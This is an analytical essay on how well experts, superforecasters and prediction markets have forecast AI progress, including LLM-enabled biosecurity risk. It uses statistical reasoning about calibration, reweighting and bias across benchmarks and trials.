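The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) shows how an error about AI capabilities can carry over into an estimate of biological risk. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, about 59% of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong geopolitical records. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would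 kill more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about the results of language model tests in early 2026.

One of these assumptions was that an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in complicated virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% without this assumption and at 1.5% with it. The generalists gave similar answers.

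The study's paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The model scored 43.8% on the test overall and beat 94% of the individual virologists on questions in their own fields.

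The participants' risk estimates also imply that they thought this unlikely to happen soon. The overall risk must be at least the chance of the capability multiplied by the risk if it arrives. They put the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the capability at 1.5%, so the chance of the capability by early 2026 could be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. This ceiling is rough, because the medians of a group's separate answers may not be consistent with each other. Anyone who accepted both figures and then learned of o3's result should have raised their risk estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that raises the expected deaths from 300 a year to 1,500.

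The timing also affects which safeguards are urgent. The median expert estimated a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A funder can leave DNA screening for later if they expect dangerous capabilities in the 2030s, but not once they learn that some already exist.

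People who followed AI closely also underestimated progress in this area. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of 421 people who forecast developments in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' forecasts were close on most benchmarks. But the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Giving a 30% chance to a single event that then happened is a mild miss, but the written explanations suggest that many respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

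The real risk of an epidemic probably did not rise fivefold when o3 passed the virology threshold, though. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but very little instruction. Some could use only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, including some without their biological safeguards. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. That is about four people against five, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but it gives no sign of a large one.

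Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was a success rate of 12% without language models and 27% with them. This time forecasters had overestimated AI, perhaps partly because working with one's hands differs from answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested biology tasks done on a computer, novices with language models outperformed expert baselines on several benchmarks.

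Before they learned the trial's results, the 77 forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They were a different panel from the earlier study's and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, but o3 had already passed the threshold that the earlier experts expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The earlier experts probably expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did and overestimated how much passing it would matter. These errors push the risk estimate in opposite directions, so the original 0.3% may have been about right for 2025's models. Critics can fairly reply that nobody should rely on errors cancelling out.

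The trial is also awkward for the critics because the virologists, who knew most about the work, made the worst forecasts. They expected 40% of the novices with language models to succeed, whereas superforecasters expected 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, with only 17 virologists, and that one result isn't enough to settle whether forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. But in this case, a funder who replaced superforecasters with specialists would have got a worse forecast.

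### The demand for a better guide

The best reply to the case against crowd forecasts is that every grant rests on some forecast, stated or not. If the funder in the example throws out the crowd's 5%, they have to use another estimate. Often this will be their own hunch, and the superforecasters' mistakes about MATH don't make that hunch more accurate.

Critics' alternatives to crowd forecasts include trend extrapolation, specialists with better records on AI, and the apparent beliefs of people inside AI companies. Each should have to pass a test at least as strict as the one the superforecasters failed. Many people forecast AI progress, so some will have done well by luck, and someone who predicts benchmark scores accurately may still be wrong about how dangerous the resulting systems are. Most strategic questions involve technology, regulation and the spread of AI through the economy, and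 no one has a proven record on all three.

A critic could answer that nobody can forecast AI well enough, so funders should prefer work that is useful whenever powerful AI arrives. In the example, that is the quick programme, which is worth 1 whether AI arrives early or late. This policy is reasonable for someone who thinks the chance of early arrival could be almost anything. But if powerful AI arrives late, the quick programme achieves only half as much as the slow one would have, and a funder can't judge whether that loss is acceptable without some idea of how likely a late arrival is.

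## The case that the miss shows scoring at work

The critics' best evidence comes from recorded forecasts. Anyone can look up that the Hypermind crowd expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH and that it reached 50.3%, because the forecasters had written down a number and a date ten months earlier, along with how unlikely they thought a much higher score was. Defenders of forecasting conclude that scoring worked, since it revealed the error precisely enough for people to correct it.

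Few other people with opinions about AI in 2021 recorded comparable forecasts. In *AI forecasting one year in*, his review of the first results, Steinhardt guessed that machine learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd, but he had no registered forecasts from them to check this. Planned Obsolescence quotes two famous scientists who admitted they were surprised. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

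Both admissions are candid, but nobody can score them. Someone who would have given a system like ChatGPT a 20% chance of arriving by 2022 should change their mind a little, but if they would have given it 0.1%, they should change it a lot. Afterwards, even that person may not remember which probability they would have given. Less candid people can quietly revise their opinion or decide that they had meant something else.

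This argument from accountability gives a funder some reason to prefer a crowd with a known error to an adviser whose errors nobody has measured, even though the adviser may be the better forecaster.

The same kind of scoring identified the superforecasters. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) points out that superforecasters who did well one year were likely, but not certain, to do well the next. Critics who now want to trust superforecasters less on AI are also relying on scored forecasts, in this case about AI.

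### From a written forecast to a correction

The process starts when a forecaster registers a probability or a range of values, along with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. The wording of that rule can affect whether a forecast counts as too low. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run computer code, compared with the 69.6% that had counted as the record in June. One of the benchmark's creators said the forecasting questions were meant to exclude calculators, but a reader found no such restriction in the text of one of them. A forecast of 80% for 2024, like the XPT experts' median, was therefore already too low if running code was allowed, but not if it was excluded.

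Once the questions resolve, someone checks whether the outcomes mostly fell above or below the forecasts, and by how much. They can then reweight the forecasters, giving more influence to those who did better. Another option is recalibration, which keeps the same forecasters but adjusts their later forecasts to correct for the size and direction of their past errors.

Both methods have some support from geopolitical forecasting. The 2018 paper *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* describes an earlier study that compared polls of forecasting teams with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. According to the paper, the polls did better once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. They made these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped.

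### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt responded to the crowd's first miss by publishing his own forecasts, with his reasoning, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* in July 2022. His research group had spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, and writing down, discussing and revising forecasts.

The MATH forecast drew on several approaches. The best score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt guessed that the score would rise at 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also listed improvements that Google had not yet made to Minerva and could easily imagine them adding more than 14 points. He estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress, based on how often AI developers had published leading language models and how often they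 worked on mathematics. Finally, he moved his forecast towards the Metaculus median of 74%, ending about a point below it.

For MMLU, he started from the 74.2% that developers could reach by combining two existing models. Other easy improvements might add five points, while progress at three-quarters of the past rate would add almost eleven. He settled on a median of 83%.

He slightly overestimated the result on MATH (69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast) and slightly underestimated the result on MMLU (86.4%, at the 66th percentile).

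Because he had published his reasoning, he could check that too, and in 2023 he found that he had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH. But he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data, and he hadn't allowed for the possibility that the next record-holder would have less specialised training than Minerva. That model had about 1.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The first oversight would have made his forecast too low and the second too high, so they partly cancelled out and his score was good despite them.

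Two good forecasts are weak evidence that Steinhardt had become well calibrated. Both outcomes would fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles a quarter of the time for a calibrated forecaster, and more often for one whose ranges were too wide. Steinhardt had also seen the Metaculus forecasts before finishing his own.

The Hypermind crowd had seen the same news about Minerva, yet its MMLU median was still below what developers could already achieve. Both Steinhardt and the crowd had learned from scoring that they had been wrong. He did better on MMLU, probably because he spent an hour working out where the next improvements would come from.

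He discussed the miss and his new predictions in an invited talk to researchers on AI and mathematics, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). He also urged other research groups to spend a meeting on the same exercise. In August 2023, the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper called in Planned Obsolescence for experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025. They argued that machine learning researchers rarely do this, that another surprise was probably coming, and that badly underestimating AI progress could be dangerous. They especially wanted forecasts of what language models would do in the real world, where experts' predictions had improved less than on benchmarks.

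Some forecasters seem to have learned since then. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts from 2025, identified two mistakes, and says he did better after correcting them.

### Reweighting the XPT's two groups

The Olympiad gold medal shows how reweighting works. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Suppose a funder starts by trusting the groups equally. After the event, the funder multiplies each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The superforecasters' new weight is

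(0.5 × 0.023) ÷ (0.5 × 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.086) ≈ 0.21,

which leaves 0.79 for the experts. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, if each weight represents the chance that the group is the one to trust.

The funder can now apply these weights to a question that hasn't resolved, such as the XPT's question about Bostrom and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which also covered dates after 2030. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians in the second and third columns:

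| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Equal weights | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 5% | 7.3% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 80.9% | 84.4% |

For 2030, the calculation is 0.21 × 1% + 0.79 × 9%, or about 7.3%. Reweighting after one event corrects the forecast only slightly. A funder who would change plans only if the chance passed 50%, as in the earlier example, would make the same decision with or without reweighting for all three dates.

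The three benchmark results also favoured the experts. If all four results were independent, the funder could multiply their ratios. The product favours the experts by about 65 to 1 and raises the 2030 figure to 8.9%. If one surprise about language models explains all four, they should count as roughly one result with a typical ratio of 2.8 to 1, and the figure is only 6.9%. These figures are rough because the benchmark probabilities seem to be for scores at least as high as the actual one, a measure that would reward anyone who always predicted perfect scores. A proper calculation would use the probability that each group gave to scores close to the actual one.

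The choice of which questions to count makes a bigger difference. Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so a funder who counted everything would keep the weights near one half and the forecast near 5%. A funder who counts only AI questions has to justify leaving out the climate questions, where the experts did worse. Leaving them out seems reasonable for a forecast about AGI, but it requires a judgement about which subjects are alike, which can't be settled by the scores.

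The experts' 9% is also too unreliable to merit much more weight, because only five domain experts answered the question and their median is simply the third-highest answer. The median was 3% among all the XPT experts who answered, a group of 12 to 15 people from various fields. With 3% in place of 9%, the same weights would raise the blend from 2% to 2.6%.

### Shifting forecasts by their past error

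Forecasts can be recalibrated without deciding which group is better. For example, Todd suggests treating AI company leaders' claims about the next six months as claims about the next six to eighteen. Recalibration assumes the error will stay about the same, but the error changed in Hypermind's second year.

Suppose someone had simply added the first year's errors, 10.4 points on MMLU and 37.6 on MATH, to the crowd's new forecasts in July 2022:

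| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2023 | With last year's error added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| MATH | 64.1% | 101.7% | 69.6% |

The correction would have worked well on MMLU, bringing the crowd's forecast almost exactly to Steinhardt's median, but on MATH it gives an impossible score above 100%. Multiplying the odds by the same factor as the first year's error, instead of adding points, avoids this but gives about 93%, much further from the outcome than the crowd's own forecast.

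The crowd had already raised its MATH forecast a great deal after Minerva, so the correction adjusted for the same error a second time. The crowd had apparently learned less from its smaller miss on MMLU. A funder who wants to adjust a crowd's forecasts therefore needs to know how far the forecasters have already adjusted them, which the record of past errors doesn't show.

The direction of the error can also differ between subjects, as it did for climate technology, and it may vary even within AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, pooled 69 resolved questions and found no evidence of bias.

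In August 2026, Cotra scored predictions she had made in January and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she doesn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for much more extreme developments, such as AI taking over nearly all AI research. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Her caution is sensible, but it weakens the case for scoring, because the forecasts that matter most to strategy are often the hardest to specify.

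### How much scoring a correction needs

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares forecasters' accuracy from one tournament season to the next. Past accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy over the whole next season, but only 0.12 to 0.14 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Past accuracy thus accounts for about half of the variation in forecasters' results over a season and about 2% of the variation in single forecasts. Giving more weight to forecasters with good records should therefore help a funder who relies on many forecasts much more than one who needs a single date for powerful AI.

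Identifying good forecasters also takes many questions. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) tested ways of identifying the better forecasters in a contest and found that the tournament's 64 matches were too few to do this well. When the researchers simulated longer tournaments of up to 1,024 matches, a method that favours people who improve the crowd's forecast benefited most.

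Rare events make the task even slower. The Olympiad medal changed the weights a lot because the event happened. When an event that superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6% doesn't happen, the superforecasters' weight rises only from 50% to 51.7%, so it takes about twenty such results to offset one event that does happen. If the experts' 8.6% were exactly right for events of this kind, it would take nearly sixty independent questions, on average, for the evidence to favour them by 20 to 1. The XPT resolved 38 questions on all subjects in its first three years.

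*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that weighting people by skill usually requires a consistent pool of forecasters as well as past outcomes. Hypermind, Metaculus and the XPT drew on largely different people. The paper proposes grading forecasters against one another when outcomes aren't available, but such grades would be unlikely to reveal an error that nearly everyone shares.

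This takes time that a funder may not have. The XPT closed in October 2022 and AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so anyone who waited for that result to correct the forecast for 2030 used up a third of the time available. Low forecasts do at least tend to fail early, as Grunewald pointed out. Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative by March. But the first errors to appear will therefore be mostly underestimates, and a funder who corrects only for those may overcorrect.

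Reweighting also can't produce a number outside the range of the forecasts it combines, and adding more questions wouldn't change that. However much weight the domain experts get, the XPT's blended forecast for 2030 can't exceed their 9%. Hadshar reports that in January 2023 the Samotsvety group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a different definition. If the right probability was closer to 31%, no weighting of the XPT's two medians could have reached it.

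Reweighting therefore helps only if somebody in the pool was nearly right, and the people most likely to be right sometimes don't submit a forecast. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

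## Whether there is a general bias or a few linked surprises

Correcting forecasts for past errors makes sense only if the errors came from a bias that will push the next forecasts the same way. Some people doubt that there is one. They accept that the forecasts in the Hypermind contest and the XPT were too low, but attribute this to a few surprises about language models, each of which raised scores on several benchmarks at once. If they are right, a funder who raises the next forecast to compensate may make a good forecast worse.

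This view still had supporters in late 2026. Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* after talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, and in it he mentions experts who don't think there is a problem at all. Alexander himself calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work elsewhere fail. He says the best human forecasters have underestimated it every year, and so have the AI systems that now match them on ordinary questions. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each) by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November.

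One such miss can't settle the matter, which depends on how many misses there were and how many separate causes they had.

### How unlucky the XPT forecasters would have to be

The XPT's figures for the four AI questions seem to be the probabilities that forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and so average about 50%. The superforecasters' figures averaged 9.7%, and the domain experts' averaged 24.6%.

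Bad luck can produce a low average, but this gets harder as the number of independent questions grows. Take two questions, and draw a square with sides of length 1. Mark the probability for one question along the bottom and the probability for the other up the side. Every point in the square is equally likely. The average is below *m* if the two probabilities add up to less than 2*m*, and the points where they do form a triangle in one corner, with area (2*m*)² ÷ 2. For *n* independent questions, the same reasoning gives a chance of

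(*nm*)ⁿ ÷ *n*!

as long as *nm* is no more than 1. (The symbol *n*! means all the whole numbers from 1 to *n* multiplied together, so 4! is 24.) For the superforecasters this is (4 × 0.097)⁴ ÷ 24, or about 0.1%. For the domain experts it is about 4%.

Suppose instead that a single surprise drove all four outcomes, so that either all of them happened or none did. A calibrated forecaster would then assign all four the same probability, and three of the questions would add no information. The chance of an average as low as 9.7% would be 9.7%.

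| Number of separate surprises | Chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' | Chance of an average as low as the domain experts' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 4% |

The truth lies between the top and bottom rows. The questions were clearly linked, since versions of GPT-4 held the records on both MMLU and MATH in June 2023. But if they had been perfectly linked, all four outcomes would have fallen at the same percentile of a group's forecasts, and they ranged from about the 80th to the 98th percentile for the superforecasters and from about the 57th to the 91st for the experts. The Olympiad gold also came later than the scores on the other three, which left more time for separate advances in mathematical reasoning.

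Two separate surprises seems a reasonable guess, one about reading and general knowledge and the other about mathematics. In that case, about one calibrated group in eight would do as badly as the domain experts did, so their results are easy to put down to luck. The superforecasters' results are harder to explain away, because only about one calibrated group in fifty would do as badly. (That doesn't mean there is a 98% chance that they were biased, which also depends on how plausible a bias was to begin with.)

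Critics looked at AI, the subject people were already arguing about, rather than searching all 38 of the XPT's resolved questions for the worst results, and all four headline results missed in the same direction. This weakens the objection that the four became famous because they were surprising. Choosing the worst few results from the whole list would make any forecaster look bad. If a calibrated forecaster answered 38 independent questions of this kind, the four lowest probabilities would average about 6%, which is lower than the superforecasters' 9.7%. The objection would be stronger if critics had ignored AI benchmarks on which progress was disappointing. One candidate is the hard part of QuALITY, where a Metaculus crowd expected too much progress, but that was a separate contest.

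### Surprises that keep coming

A single surprise can explain many misses that happen at the same time, but it less easily explains misses that continue after everyone has heard about it. Forecasters who have fully taken the last surprise into account should be about as likely to overestimate progress next time as to underestimate it.

The Hypermind crowd underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU before Minerva. It did so again afterward, though only slightly on MATH. The XPT's final forecasts, also made after Minerva, were too low as well.

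These misses are fewer separate surprises than they seem, because GPT-4 arrived during both the second Hypermind year and the period that the XPT questions covered. Counting those two misses as one leaves one miss before Minerva and one after it. Todd found that most forecasters were again too low over the 18 months to October 2026, which makes three. An unbiased crowd would be too low three times in a row about once in eight tries, and the size of some of the misses makes luck even less likely. But these were different crowds with different incentives, and Metaculus got the June 2023 scores about right with the same public information.

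So a single unlucky surprise probably doesn't explain all the errors in benchmark forecasts. Other kinds of AI forecasts provide stronger evidence against a general bias.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prize money. The 111 questions covered outcomes from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in the crowd's final forecast, reversing the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress. In a standard statistical test, those percentiles did not differ significantly from the even spread expected of a calibrated crowd.

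When Prieto divided the questions by type, however, the crowd had erred in different directions:

| Type of question | Example | How the crowd did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of text or image understanding | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too much |
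| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but within the range of chance |

Opposite errors can cancel out in a pooled test. Suppose a crowd answers fifty questions about benchmarks and fifty about computing power. The benchmark outcomes all fall in the top half of the crowd's forecast distributions and the computing outcomes all fall in the bottom half, spread evenly within each half. The hundred outcomes together would look unbiased, even though the type of question would predict the direction of every error.

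Prieto's pooled test could also have missed a moderate bias. With 69 independent questions, such a test usually detects a problem only if the share of outcomes below some percentile is off by at least about 16 percentage points. A crowd whose medians were too low on 60% of questions, instead of the expected 50%, would usually pass.

For a funder planning safety work, the benchmark questions matter more than those about supercomputers or paper counts, which have little bearing on how soon AI systems will become dangerous. Benchmarks are imperfect, but they measure what the systems can do. The overestimates of computing power included forecasts about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto points out that some of the top machines had no graphics chips. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth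 of the field.

The tournament therefore gives good reason to reject the claim that forecasters underestimate everything about AI, and fairly good reason to accept that they underestimated progress on benchmarks. The gap between the benchmark questions and the others was too large to attribute to chance, though this is less certain for the economic questions. Prieto also found no obvious common cause behind the largest misses, and unlike the first MATH miss, none of them came from a paper published just before the deadline.

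An unbiased forecast can still be a poor one. Prieto used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.7 on the tournament's questions, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions. When the crowd expected too much progress, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles. If the crowd were calibrated, outcomes would land between those percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. The forecasts were wrong by a lot in both directions, so correcting for the average error would have helped a funder little.

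Older results also suggest that forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which Prieto cites, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Before the main tournament got going, Metaculus also put AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. The 34 questions that have resolved show no sign of bias in either direction, but they are too few to compare types of question.

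Nearly all of this evidence predates the period that matters most now. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and Prieto felt in 2023 that the situation had already changed. Even if forecasters showed no bias on questions resolved by then, they may have developed one later.

### The AI researchers who got it right in 2016

Katja Grace's 2016 survey is another reason to doubt that experts always underestimate AI. In it, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones had come later than the researchers expected or were overdue, and six had come earlier. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. The only milestone outside their 90% intervals was beating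 the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done.

The milestones that happened were often not the ones the researchers had expected first. Going by their median dates, eleven of the 32 should have happened by 2023. Alexander judged that eleven had, but only five of those were among the eleven expected. Folding laundry was overdue, for instance, while AI could write simple Python code five years ahead of schedule. For a funder, this survey would have been an excellent guide to how many milestones AI would reach, but a much worse guide to which dangerous ability would come first.

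There is also some evidence that the researchers hadn't thought hard about the dates. Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. She also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which she regarded as much the same question, and the median answer was 2138.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different respondents. This time, nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later. The count is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because it was bound to be one-sided. None of the 2022 median dates was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could yet be late when Alexander checked in 2023.

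The nine early milestones also amount to fewer than nine separate surprises. Three had happened before the survey began. For example, AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent didn't expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Five more came from a single product, ChatGPT, which was released about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

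The ChatGPT milestones fit the idea of a few linked surprises very well. The three old ones don't, because AI had already achieved them, so no future progress on them could surprise anyone. Respondents may have thought a question about a past achievement must be a trick and looked for a harder meaning. But if they hadn't kept up with the news, their forecasts would repeatedly be too late, which is a bias.

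Alexander noticed that the predicted date for the median milestone had moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If respondents had particular dates in mind, their answers should have moved only when they learned something new, whereas if they were saying "about six years from now" each time, the answers would have moved by six years. The actual shift was halfway between. This makes the 2016 survey's success look partly like luck, because answers of about five to ten years happened to fit AI's progress over the next seven years.

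The 2016 survey's record has also got worse since Alexander graded it. The respondents' median date for AI proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was 2066, the most distant for any milestone in the survey, but AI did it about forty years early.

### Coding tools that slowed programmers down

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. Machine learning experts predicted that the tools would cut task times by 38%, and economists predicted 39%, but the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

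METR began a follow-up later in 2025. Among programmers from the first trial, it estimated that AI now cut the time tasks took by 18%, with an uncertainty range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. By then, many programmers were unwilling to include tasks that they might have to do without AI. That probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helped most, so the true saving may have been larger. The experts' forecasts were far too high for the date they were asked about, but they may have been right about where the tools were heading.

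Active Site's laboratory trial with novices is similar, because forecasters expected language models to help with practical virology much more than they did. In both trials, people who had seen AI do well on tests seem to have assumed it would help people equally well with their work. Two trials on two kinds of work are too few to show that people generally overestimate AI's usefulness. But they make it hard to argue that forecasters always expect too little, and they are consistent with the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated several other measures.

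They also show why raising every forecast about AI by the same amount would be a mistake. A funder who had multiplied all forecasts by the size of the benchmark errors would have expected even more from the coding tools and been further from the result. But a funder deciding when to prepare for systems that can do dangerous work without a person to slow them down may learn more from the benchmark errors than from trials of people using AI.

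### One million forecasts

In October 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a much larger test of forecasting in the journal *PNAS*. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), where a contract's price serves as the crowd's probability. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

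Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) reports that the crowds were well calibrated overall. An early version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the crowds were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. After that, accuracy improved mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

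The researchers also found errors that went in the same direction across a whole subject. The crowds overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events connected with elections. The technology result looks like the opposite of what happened with AI benchmarks.

These findings are compatible because the technology category is much broader than AI benchmarks. It can include questions about rocket launches, new phones or a company's market share. Even questions about AI often have little to do with AI's capabilities. For example, Metaculus once asked whether Google or DeepMind would give outside programmers access to a large language model before April. If forecasters gave this too high a probability, they expected the company to act sooner than it did, but that error doesn't show whether they underestimated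 the model's capabilities.

Suppose forecasters answer 1,000 questions about technology and give every event a 20% chance. In this example, 900 of the questions are about product launches and other company decisions, and 15% of those events happen. The other 100 are about AI capabilities, and 40% of those events happen.

| Questions | Number | Events forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
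| Launches and company decisions | 900 | 180 | 135 |
| AI capabilities | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| All technology | 1,000 | 200 | 175 |

Forecasters expected too many events across the category as a whole, but only half as many advances in AI capabilities as occurred. An overall figure based on a million questions would be very precise, but it still would not show that forecasters underestimated these advances.

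The direction of a question's wording also matters. If a question asks whether an AI system will still hold a record in December, a forecast that is too high means forecasters expected too little progress. Prieto reversed the scale to avoid this problem, but a finding that crowds overestimate technology events in general doesn't show whether they overestimate technological progress.

Another reason not to read too much into good average calibration is that a market can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information, as Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. The real markets did carry some, since their accuracy improved as events came closer. But a crowd can be well calibrated across a million questions and still be badly wrong about the few that a particular funder depends on.

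Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often an event had happened before, but their lead was only about 70% as large on the AI questions as on all questions. This might mean that AI is harder to forecast, or just that Metaculus asks harder questions about it. It doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much AI progress or too little.

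The million forecasts do count against the idea that people who forecast technology naturally expect too little. They fit better with the XPT's results on climate technology, where both groups expected far too much. A funder has no reason to raise a crowd's forecasts about technology in general, or even about everything to do with AI. The case for raising forecasts about the capabilities that benchmarks measure is much better, but it rests on a few dozen questions and perhaps three or four separate surprises.

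## Why the forecasts were too low, and whether the causes can be fixed

Whether a funder should raise the next forecast of a benchmark score depends on why earlier forecasts were too low. Forecasters who misread a trend can learn to read it better, but they can learn much less from failing to foresee an invention that only a few people at one company knew about.

Forecasters' written reasons offer some clues. The XPT's teams wrote up the arguments behind their forecasts, and so did some of the 421 people whose forecasts for 2025 Epoch AI analysed. Those forecasts came from a survey by AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025), so the answers also show how forecasters reacted to a surprise. However, only a few dozen respondents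 gave reasons, and people can pick a number first and think of reasons afterwards.

### Reading an S-curve as a straight line

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100%. This happens if a benchmark has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, because an AI that improves steadily will solve problems fastest when it reaches the medium ones.

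Todd blames some of his low forecasts on misreading the bottom of this curve. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. AI passed that score within months.

Log-odds turn an S-curve of this kind into a straight line. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, the formula is

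log-odds = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).

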